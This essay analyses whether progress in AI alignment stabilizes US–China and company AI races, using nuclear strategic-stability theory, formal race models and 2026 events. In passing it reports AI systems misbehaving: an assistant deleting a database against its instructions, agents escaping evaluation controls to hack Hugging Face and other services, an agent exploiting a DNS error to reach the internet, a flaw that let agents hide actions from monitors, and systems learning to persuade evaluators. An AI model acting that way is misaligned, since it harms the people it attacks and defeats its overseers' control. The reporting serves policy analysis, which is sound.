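# Whether advances in AI alignment and reliability are strategically stabilizing

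## What alignment, reliability and strategic stability mean

The United States and China, and the companies based in them, are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). They face two dangers. An AI system might escape human control and harm everyone, or a rival might get a powerful system first and use it. To reduce the first danger, researchers in AI alignment and reliability try to build systems that do what their makers want and rarely fail. Whether their success would also make the rivals safer from one another is a question of strategic stability, a concept that American strategists developed for nuclear weapons around 1960.

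### Alignment, reliability and loss of control

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or operators intend. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, notes that definitions often centre instead on whether a system follows a written set of instructions. Under either definition, the intentions need not be good, so a system that faithfully helps a government coerce its neighbours is well aligned with that government.

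Reliability is the degree to which a system performs as specified across the conditions it meets, including unfamiliar ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car-making to divide it into four parts: whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it holds up when conditions change, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. The paper does not measure value alignment. One of its reliability scores reflects how consistent an agent's results are, whether or not the agent succeeds. The score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over several runs of the same task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

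A system can be reliable without being aligned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems learned from people's feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. They did well at what the training rewarded, which was not what anyone wanted. The more familiar case is a system that is aligned but unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that understands "cancel my subscription" but fails at "end my plan". The agent has the right goal but fails when the wording is unfamiliar.

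Real incidents are harder to sort. An AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues treat the case as a failure of reliability, but an observer could as easily call it misalignment, and a single event does not settle the matter. Repetition can. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

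error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, as a system with a wrong goal would. Variance is how much results differ between attempts. Researchers found that on every task they measured, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That forecast is based on models from 2025 and mostly on tasks with a known right answer, so it may not apply to much stronger systems. The distinction between bias and variance still applies to those systems, since combining many attempts reduces variance but doesn't correct a wrong goal.

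Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for its severe forms: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. Alignment affects the propensity, and a bad propensity can arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Extinction would be a shared disaster, meaning one that harms every rival, whoever caused it.

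### Strategic stability

In the late 1950s most Americans who thought about disarmament saw it as the opposite of military policy. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls that anyone who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on communism. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argued instead that a country should want its retaliatory forces to be more secure, less prone to accidents and under less pressure to fire quickly, and should be willing to work with its enemies to achieve this.

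Schelling, an economist, and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the full argument in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), quotes the book's three objectives: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes. Even committed cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things. As Jervis explains, Schelling and Halperin's argument was surprising because they found the common interest in military policy itself, where conflict seemed sharpest.

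Their central mechanism can lead to war even when neither side wants it. Suppose that striking first brings a large advantage, and that a government which prefers peace comes to think war is likely. It now sees its choice as attacking or being attacked, so it prepares to strike. Its rival observes the preparations and reasons in the same way. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Crisis stability is the absence of such pressure to strike first, and arms-race stability is the absence of a similar pressure to build up forces.

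Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) treats crisis stability and arms race stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its nuclear forces may fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike, and the news appears to have contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba. On Acton's definition, a relationship is unstable if either side perceives an incentive to take such steps, even if the incentive is not real.

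Acton applies the term "strategic stability" only to nuclear weapons. Applied to AI, it means that rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to rush a buildup or deployment. The first strike could be sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to disable a rival's AI project before it can give the rival dominance.

Gavin (2026) criticizes the concept in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, arguing that surprise attacks and accidents driven by military technology have rarely caused modern wars. Historians now mostly see the outbreak of war in 1914 as a deliberate political process, and a political bargain resolved the Berlin crisis of 1961. This history is a fair warning against expecting too much of any technical fix, including AI alignment. But it does not make the concept useless, because Schelling never held that weapons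 alone cause wars. Acton defends the narrower point that once relations have broken down for other reasons, nobody should feel forced to attack first.

### Two opposed claims about alignment

One claim is that better alignment is stabilizing because it removes a danger all rivals share. Schelling made the same case for less accident-prone military forces. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads AI developers to cut corners on safety, which could lead to catastrophic accidents. If systems were easier to align, cutting corners would do less harm.

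The opposing claim is that better alignment removes a reason for restraint, because a leader who does not fear losing control of events can hold out longer in a crisis. In his writings on coercion, which Gavin finds hard to reconcile with his writings on arms control, Schelling treated the risk that events might slip out of control as a source of pressure on both sides. Jervis gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, where President Kennedy's urgency towards the end came partly from fear that someone lower in the chain of command would make a terrible mistake.

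Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that three dangers should lead states to prefer mutual restraint over a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. The dangers are loss of control, war between great powers, and a concentration of power that could destroy liberal democracy. The last two remain even if the system obeys its owner. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state racing for dominance threatens other states' survival whether it loses control of its AI or keeps control of a powerful one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using computer chips to enforce agreements, warns that even an agreement that fully solved loss of control might not stop one state's growing lead from upsetting the balance of power.

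Both claims can be true at once. Each use of AI may become safer while states use it sooner and more boldly.

### The deployment rule

A simple rule makes the trade-off explicit. A state deploys a new AI system now, instead of waiting, when

*G* > *p* × *C*

Here *G* is the expected gain from not falling behind, *p* is the chance that deploying causes a disaster, and *C* is the loss the deciding state would suffer in that disaster. *C* includes harm to other countries only if the government cares about it. If *G* is 10 and *C* is 200, the government waits as long as it thinks *p* is above 5%. If alignment research lowers *p* from 8% to 2%, the government deploys, even though *G* and *C* have not changed.

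Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model close to this rule. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and a racing state that wins causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15%. After some rearrangement, their condition for a state to pause when its rival also pauses reads

(1 − *s*)(1 + *C*) ≥ *W* × (1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*))

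On the left, 1 − *s* is the chance of disaster and 1 + *C* is the full loss, since the state loses its victory and also suffers the damage *C*. On the right, *W* is the winner's advantage over the loser, *P* is the state's chance of winning if both pause, and *B* measures how much speed a state gains by racing. The table shows how bad a disaster must be before a state pauses, in multiples of the value of a safe victory. It assumes equally capable states, a winner who takes everything, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues examine. They fix the risk at 15%; the 5% rows apply their formulas to a technology that is safer for both states.

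| Chance of disaster from racing | Speed that racing buys | Threshold if the rival pauses | Threshold if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | full | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | full | 6.8 | 32 |
| 5% | reduced | 2.9 | 5.2 |

If alignment research cuts the risk and slows nobody down, a disaster must look about four times as bad before a state will keep to a mutual pause. The last row follows the model's own assumption that extra safety slows development. This slowdown is a form of alignment tax, the extra expense, delay or lost performance that comes with making a system aligned. With the tax, the mutual pause loses less of its appeal, and a state whose rival is already racing becomes more willing to pause, because the racer gains a smaller lead. A government that rates extinction at a hundred times the value of victory pauses in every row. The effect matters for governments in the middle, which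 fear a disaster but do not think it infinitely bad.

Alignment progress may also shift the other terms of the rule. *G* rises if a controllable system is more useful, since a laggard, the rival behind in capability, then has more to lose by waiting. Being behind does seem to change behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory race in which participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option. *C* can rise too. The essay *AI Safety* (2024) compares safety measures to a climber's chalk, which lets her get higher before she falls. If failure is certain in the end, a safeguard that only postpones it means the system will be more powerful when it fails. That argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain, which many alignment researchers would reject. Better safeguards might equally lower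 *C* by letting people contain a failure early.

### What the answer depends on

"Progress in alignment" can mean that each deployment becomes less risky, or that safety knowledge grows faster. These can have opposite effects. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk disaster whenever their capabilities exceed a steadily rising level of safety. Reducing the risk from a given excess favours racing, or developing at full speed. Faster growth in safety favours pacing, or holding capability to the level that safety knowledge can support, because the wait is shorter.

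The effect of an advance also depends on who can use it. If only one rival has a technique, it lowers *p* for that rival alone, and the other faces a competitor who can deploy sooner. If everyone has it, *p* falls even for the least careful.

Governments apply the rule with their own estimates of *p*, and those estimates can be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever its actual state. A government that wrongly trusts its system will deploy it as readily as one whose trust is justified, and a rival may be unable to tell which it faces.

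Finally, the kind of stability at stake depends on the setting. Civilian developers decide over months or years, so alignment there bears mainly on arms-race stability. It bears on crisis stability when commanders rely on AI in a confrontation, where they may have only minutes to decide. However, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A method that makes a commercial agent dependable may therefore also make a weapon dependable.

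## Whether fear of losing control slows AI rivals

Better alignment can remove a restraint only if someone is now holding back for fear of losing control. In 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies asked for slower development, OpenAI twice stopped training its strongest models, and the United States and China began talking about AI incidents. Companies have shown some such restraint for short periods, but the two governments showed almost none up to their September summit.

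### How a shared fear could hold rivals back

Fear of losing control can slow a company or government only if it thinks racing ahead could cause a disaster it would suffer itself. It must also believe that its rival sees the danger and will hold back in return. A very frightened actor may stop without expecting its rival to, but one that is only worried will not, because it would fall behind and still be exposed to a disaster caused by its rival.

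The deployment rule can express this. Suppose that anyone who races has a chance *p* of causing a shared disaster, which costs each side *C*. Let *q* be the actor's estimate of the chance that its rival holds back, *A* the gain from getting ahead of a rival that does, and *L* the loss from falling behind one that does not. Leaving aside the small chance that both cause a disaster, the actor holds back when

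*p* × *C* > *q* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × *L*

The right-hand side is *G* in the deployment rule. For a government that fears domination more than it wants to dominate, *L* is larger than *A*, so trust in the rival makes *G* smaller. The table shows how much trust an actor needs with illustrative values of 200 for *C*, 4 for *A* and 16 for *L*.

| Chance of disaster from one racer | Trust (*q*) needed to hold back |
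|---|---|
| 9% | none |
| 5% | above 50% |
| 3% | above 83% |
| 1% | no amount is enough |

The effect of alignment research on AI rivals depends on how much they fear losing control and how much they trust each other to hold back. If the research lowers the risk of losing control from 5% to 3% for everyone, a pause collapses between rivals who each see a 60% chance that the other will hold back, even though neither has become more hostile. If they had each seen a 30% chance, they would already have been racing, and the same research would only have made the race safer.

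### What company leaders have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also said at Davos that he would prefer a slower pace. But he thought this was difficult because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology about as fast, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He suggested that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between companies like his and Hassabis's, which could reach an agreement.

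Each of the two men knew that the other shared his fear, but neither expected China to hold back too. Days later Amodei published an even gloomier essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay as calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization can hardly restrain it.

In July, employees of the leading companies tried to make the worry common knowledge, meaning that everyone has it and everyone knows that the others do. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing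 down, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that rivals may need a way to coordinate.

Amodei went further in September. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models, similar to aviation regulation, and warned against anything stricter until the evidence supported it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he concluded that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and he gave two reasons.

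One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

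By pacing, Amodei does not mean a halt. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing in their model of two firms. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
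3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed immediately and unconditionally to inspection by the evaluators, but the limits on speed depend on other companies agreeing to them. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let the companies keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead, which implies that he does not expect anyone to give these up by slowing down alone.

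*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably to the call. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the companies have shared safety standards. OpenAI has promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

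Others objected to the call for a slowdown. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, lists Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among the American technology figures who do not support the call. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that he worries more about a few companies and countries controlling AI. When his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked the work, and the team turned to an open model from China.

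Karpf's suspicion has some merit, since a general slowdown would keep the leader in front. Companies that are behind can also gain if the leader slows more than they do. A company's endorsement of pacing is therefore weak evidence that it fears losing control until it gives something up.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did give something up by pausing work twice. The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident in July, when an unreleased research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed the work in stages.

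A second worry arose on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's safety rules.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company intended to release. During the pause, engineers strengthened the barriers around research systems, tested them with simulated attacks and extended monitoring to more of the training. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs went ahead to provide evidence about the models' behaviour. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the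 models it monitors, and the company refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The next pause began on September 20. An agent in training, working on a search task, found a configuration error in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI described the episode in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

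OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Before work resumed, it blocked the route to the internet at two independent layers and barred training runs from internet access. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. By November, it could cut off the output of any research model within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

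The timing of OpenAI's September pause suggests that the company did not stop because it expected its rivals to do the same. News of the pause came out only around September 25, about five days after it began, so competitors could not have responded at first. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's condition for resuming, "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which does not mention competitors. Altman had already told the Security Council on September 23 that his company had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg observes that this undercuts the industry's usual argument that nobody can leave the race.

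A company can have good reasons to pause alone, because the victims of its agents may sue it, lawmakers may regulate it, and customers may leave. OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and Condon describes pressure from lawmakers to slow down. In the deployment rule, *C* already included large losses to the company, even without a catastrophe for humanity. *G* was small, because a company loses little ground in 11 days. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI feared an accident more than losing a week or two, but not that it would give up six months. Amodei thinks the useful amount of extra time is a year or two, which no company has offered on its own.

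Better alignment would weaken this restraint, as its advocates intend. Pachocki argues for slowing down because alignment and monitoring remain unsolved, and Amodei wants to slow capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Neither argument applies once safety work has caught up. A pause can also end because containment improves. OpenAI resumed work because it had better barriers and monitoring, though it stated in its November document, as 日本時事新聞 reports, that at the present level of research it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training.

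It therefore matters whether the new confidence is justified. Earlier in the year, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaw, but Reuters notes that they had not verified the fix.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

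Governments can impose a slowdown that no company would accept alone, and the companies' main excuse for haste is a foreign rival. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington in September. Just before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called their meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although Biden administration officials had discussed AI's risks with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

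Bessent said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the American and Chinese governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. This would help crisis stability, but it would not slow development. It might even make moving fast slightly less frightening, because an accident would be less likely to lead to a conflict.

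Xi and Trump spoke about control of AI in very different ways. Standing next to Trump at the White House on September 24, Xi called for ensuring that the development of AI "is always under human control". On the same day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

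According to Condon, Trump agreed with Xi to share information about AI dangers and to coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. But Trump believes fears about AI are overblown, and he told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", he said.

That remark presents a call for caution as a manoeuvre by competitors. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report from the week before the summit, describes the same suspicion on both sides. Trump has claimed that regulation could let China overtake the United States. Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and Beijing accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly.

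Amodei's September essay made the suspicion worse. He wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Beijing's complaint is understandable, since agreeing to slow down while the United States keeps the better chips would mean agreeing to stay behind.

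In July, Beijing launched its own coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to others. Roytburg reads the warning as a reference to American controls on chips.

Each step by which fear of losing control could restrain the two states is therefore weak. The American president does not think the danger is serious. He also claims that China wants to leave the technology alone, so he does not think Xi has a fear that might hold China back. And he expects any American restraint to benefit China. Xi has named human control as a goal, but his statement at the summit contained no offer to slow Chinese developers.

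Some evidence points the other way. Bessent's proposal suggests that some people in Washington fear a serious incident, and Roytburg thinks it shows a gap between the administration's public position and its private diplomacy. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, said in September that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks a formal agreement may be nearly impossible and would settle for both leaders acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. While they have yet to do even that, there is little restraint for alignment progress to remove. But progress could still prevent restraint from developing if it reassured the leaders before they acknowledged the risks.

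### The Trinity test

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows that a government can proceed even after its own scientists have raised the possibility of a global disaster. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues in Berkeley that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that reaction released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the fire would spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled in his memoirs that he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk ending humanity.

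Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, soon calculated that the burning region would lose energy as radiation much faster than the fusion of nitrogen could supply it, so the reaction would die out. The project went on, and its scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in the Trinity test. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe disputed this account, saying that the scientists had found the reaction to be impossible and had never put a probability on it. A Los Alamos report of 1946 confirmed that the danger was remote, but it also recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

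The scientists took the danger seriously for as long as they were unsure of it, and they went ahead because a calculation had persuaded them that it was negligible. The story therefore does not prove, as people sometimes claim, that a government at war will risk destroying the planet. In the terms of the deployment rule, better safety knowledge brought *p* close to zero and left no reason to stop, as alignment progress would if it succeeded completely.

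The calculation did not undo any mutual restraint, because there was none. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. So leading figures on both sides had heard of a danger of this kind, but neither side knew that the other had, and during a war neither could have trusted the other to stop.

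The American programme also continued after the rivalry that started it had ended. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test, but the war against Japan went on, and the bomb might end it. A government that starts a race out of fear may continue it for other reasons once the fear has gone.

The atmosphere was an easier case than AI, because physicists could work out from known laws how a hot gas loses energy. Nobody can yet predict in the same way how an AI system will behave if it is more capable than those its makers have tested. Experts advising a government on loss of control in 2026 will therefore disagree, which leaves the decision to leaders who may already want to go ahead. Trump has responded to calls for a slowdown from the heads of two leading AI companies by saying that the United States is ahead and intends to stay there.

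## How safer technology can raise total risk

A government that adopts a risky technology also has to decide how aggressively to use it. It could let an AI system choose military targets or only suggest them, and it could deploy the system now or after three more years of testing. Better alignment makes each option less dangerous, and the government may respond by picking a more aggressive one. This response, called risk compensation, usually cancels part of the safety gain. In several formal models, under certain conditions, it leaves the total risk of disaster unchanged or higher than before.

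### Risk compensation and moral hazard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on technology races between states, distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard. Risk compensation is taking more risk because an act has become less likely to do harm, as when a driver speeds up because her brakes have improved. Moral hazard is taking more risk because another party will now bear the harm, as when a driver speeds up because his new insurance will pay for the damage.

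In the deployment rule, *G* > *p* × *C*, an alignment advance lowers *p*, which can lead to risk compensation. A bunker that would protect only the country's leaders lowers their *C*, which can lead to moral hazard. Moral hazard is less likely with AI because a shared disaster would also hit whoever caused it, but this does not prevent risk compensation. Leaders who care a great deal about their own citizens may still take a bolder step once it looks safer.

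An AI company can also offset a safety gain by cutting its own safety budget when outsiders do safety work for it. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell calls this separate problem "crowding out" and uses "risk compensation" only for the choice of a more capable or more widely used system.

### A race between two states

Stafford and colleagues model two states racing to make a new technology work, where the first to succeed gains a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. Both states can see both levels. Each then chooses how capable a version to deploy, from nothing up to the limit of its knowledge, which is called full deployment. A state at level 2 can also choose partial deployment, using a level-1 version that it understands better.

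Until a state reaches level 3, an attempt can bring victory, cause a disaster or come to nothing. More capable versions of the technology are more likely to bring victory, and full deployment is more likely to cause a disaster than partial deployment. If one state deploys more fully than the other, it goes first, and the other gets its turn only if the first attempt comes to nothing. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk, which gives both states a reason to wait.

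The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets minus the level of enmity, and both sides get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so the model covers only rivals who would rather lose than have a disaster.

In the paper's main example, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and each has a 25% chance of moving up in any period. Partial deployment causes a disaster 5% of the time. Enmity is 0.3, which makes losing about a third as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues then vary the risk of full deployment and look for the safest pattern of behaviour that neither side would want to abandon.

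- Below about 17%, both states always deploy fully.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back, because the only version it can build is too dangerous. The leader deploys partially. If the laggard catches up, both deploy fully.
- Above about 20%, even tied rivals choose partial deployment. The leader then has less to fear from being caught, so it stops deploying and waits for level 3.

Solving the model with these values gives the chance that the race ends in disaster. The last column shows the result for an enmity of 0.6, the paper's other example.

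| Risk of each full deployment | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

Between the milder rivals, research that cuts the risk of full deployment from 22% to 15% makes a disaster about four times as likely. At 22% the leader waits. The laggard then has a 43% chance of catching up before the leader masters the technology, and if it catches up, the cautious contest that follows ends in disaster about 9% of the time, so the total risk is about 4%. At 15% the leader deploys fully in the first period, which carries a 15% chance of disaster. Further progress lowers the total risk again, but even at 6% the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%.

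Between the more bitter rivals, the same research lowers total risk from 24% to 16%. They were already deploying fully, so the research had no restraint to undo. With an enmity of 0.6, the laggard starts to hold back only when full deployment carries a risk of about 31%, so safety research can raise total risk only if the technology starts out more dangerous than that. Hostility makes safety research less likely to backfire, but it does not make anyone safer, since total risk in the last column is never lower than in the middle one.

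The jump is large partly because the model gives states only three levels to choose from, so a small change in risk can move them from waiting to an all-out attempt. The results also describe the best case, in which states trust each other to hold back. In the middle range of risk, each state holds back only if it expects the other to, and without that trust there is no restraint for safety research to undo. Other assumptions matter less. Stafford and colleagues find much the same pattern with more than two racers, when a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it, and when even the highest level of knowledge is not perfectly safe.

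They apply the result to weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. In 2022, they wrote that the major powers had refrained from fielding such weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that the weapons are good enough to field while substantial risks remain. They advise caution about when to share safety research, and suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that governments choose it over the riskier one.

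### A single developer

Safety research can backfire without a rival. In Trammell's model, one AI company chooses how capable a system to deploy, and other people do the safety work. If capability is *x* and the amount of safety work is *S*, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*x*/*S*), where e is about 2.718. The company values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *x* + *k*. Here *k* measures how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The company therefore maximizes

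(*x* + *k*) × e^(−*x*/*S*)

The company's best choice is *x* = *S* − *k*, or no deployment if *S* is smaller than *k*. If it deploys, the chance of survival is therefore e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

If *k* is zero, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does, because the company fully offsets every safety gain by deploying a more capable system. If *k* is positive, as it is for anyone who prefers life without AI to a catastrophe, the company more than offsets the gain, so more safety work lowers the chance of survival. If *k* is negative, which would require the company to think life without AI worse than the catastrophe, it offsets only part of the gain.

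These results assume that more capability is always worth having. Trammell points out that this is unrealistic, since extra capability costs money and eventually stops being useful. The table sets *k* at 10 and compares a company that faces no such limit with one that gains nothing from capability beyond 10.

| Safety work | Capability without a limit | Chance of survival | Capability with a limit | Chance of survival |
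|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 10 | 90% |

If there is a limit to how much risk people have reason to take, safety work first makes a catastrophe more likely and then less likely. Aviation followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and few people would die in crashes. Engineers made flying safe enough to be popular, and the total number of crashes rose. Further improvements then made each flight much safer, and pilots did not become reckless in response, because they gain very little from flying an airliner recklessly.

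Trammell compares the backfiring to a government that wants people to eat more potatoes but pays for better ways to grow carrots. In his formula, doubling the safety work lets the company double its capability at the same risk, so the research reduces the risk of adding capability, and the company adds more. Research that mostly protects modest systems instead reduces how much capability the company must give up to be safer. He therefore recommends, other things being equal, safety work on the medium-capability systems that companies were going to deploy anyway. Stafford and colleagues give similar advice about weapons.

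Overconfidence in safety raises the risk further. Suppose *k* is 10 and *S* is 20, but the company believes *S* is 40. It chooses a capability of 30 instead of 10, and its chance of survival drops from 61% to 22%. A reader of the essay concluded that it can be worth spending time showing people how little a safety measure has achieved.

Trammell's *k* offers a second explanation for the difference between mild and bitter rivals. Holding back in a race risks defeat, so the more a government fears defeat, the less it values the outcome without deployment, and the smaller *k* becomes. A government with a smaller *k* faces far more danger, but a safety gain reduces its chance of survival by less. With *k* at 10, raising *S* from 10 to 20 lowers the chance of survival from 100% to 61%. With *k* at 2, the same change lowers it only from 45% to 41%.

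### When the offset is only partial

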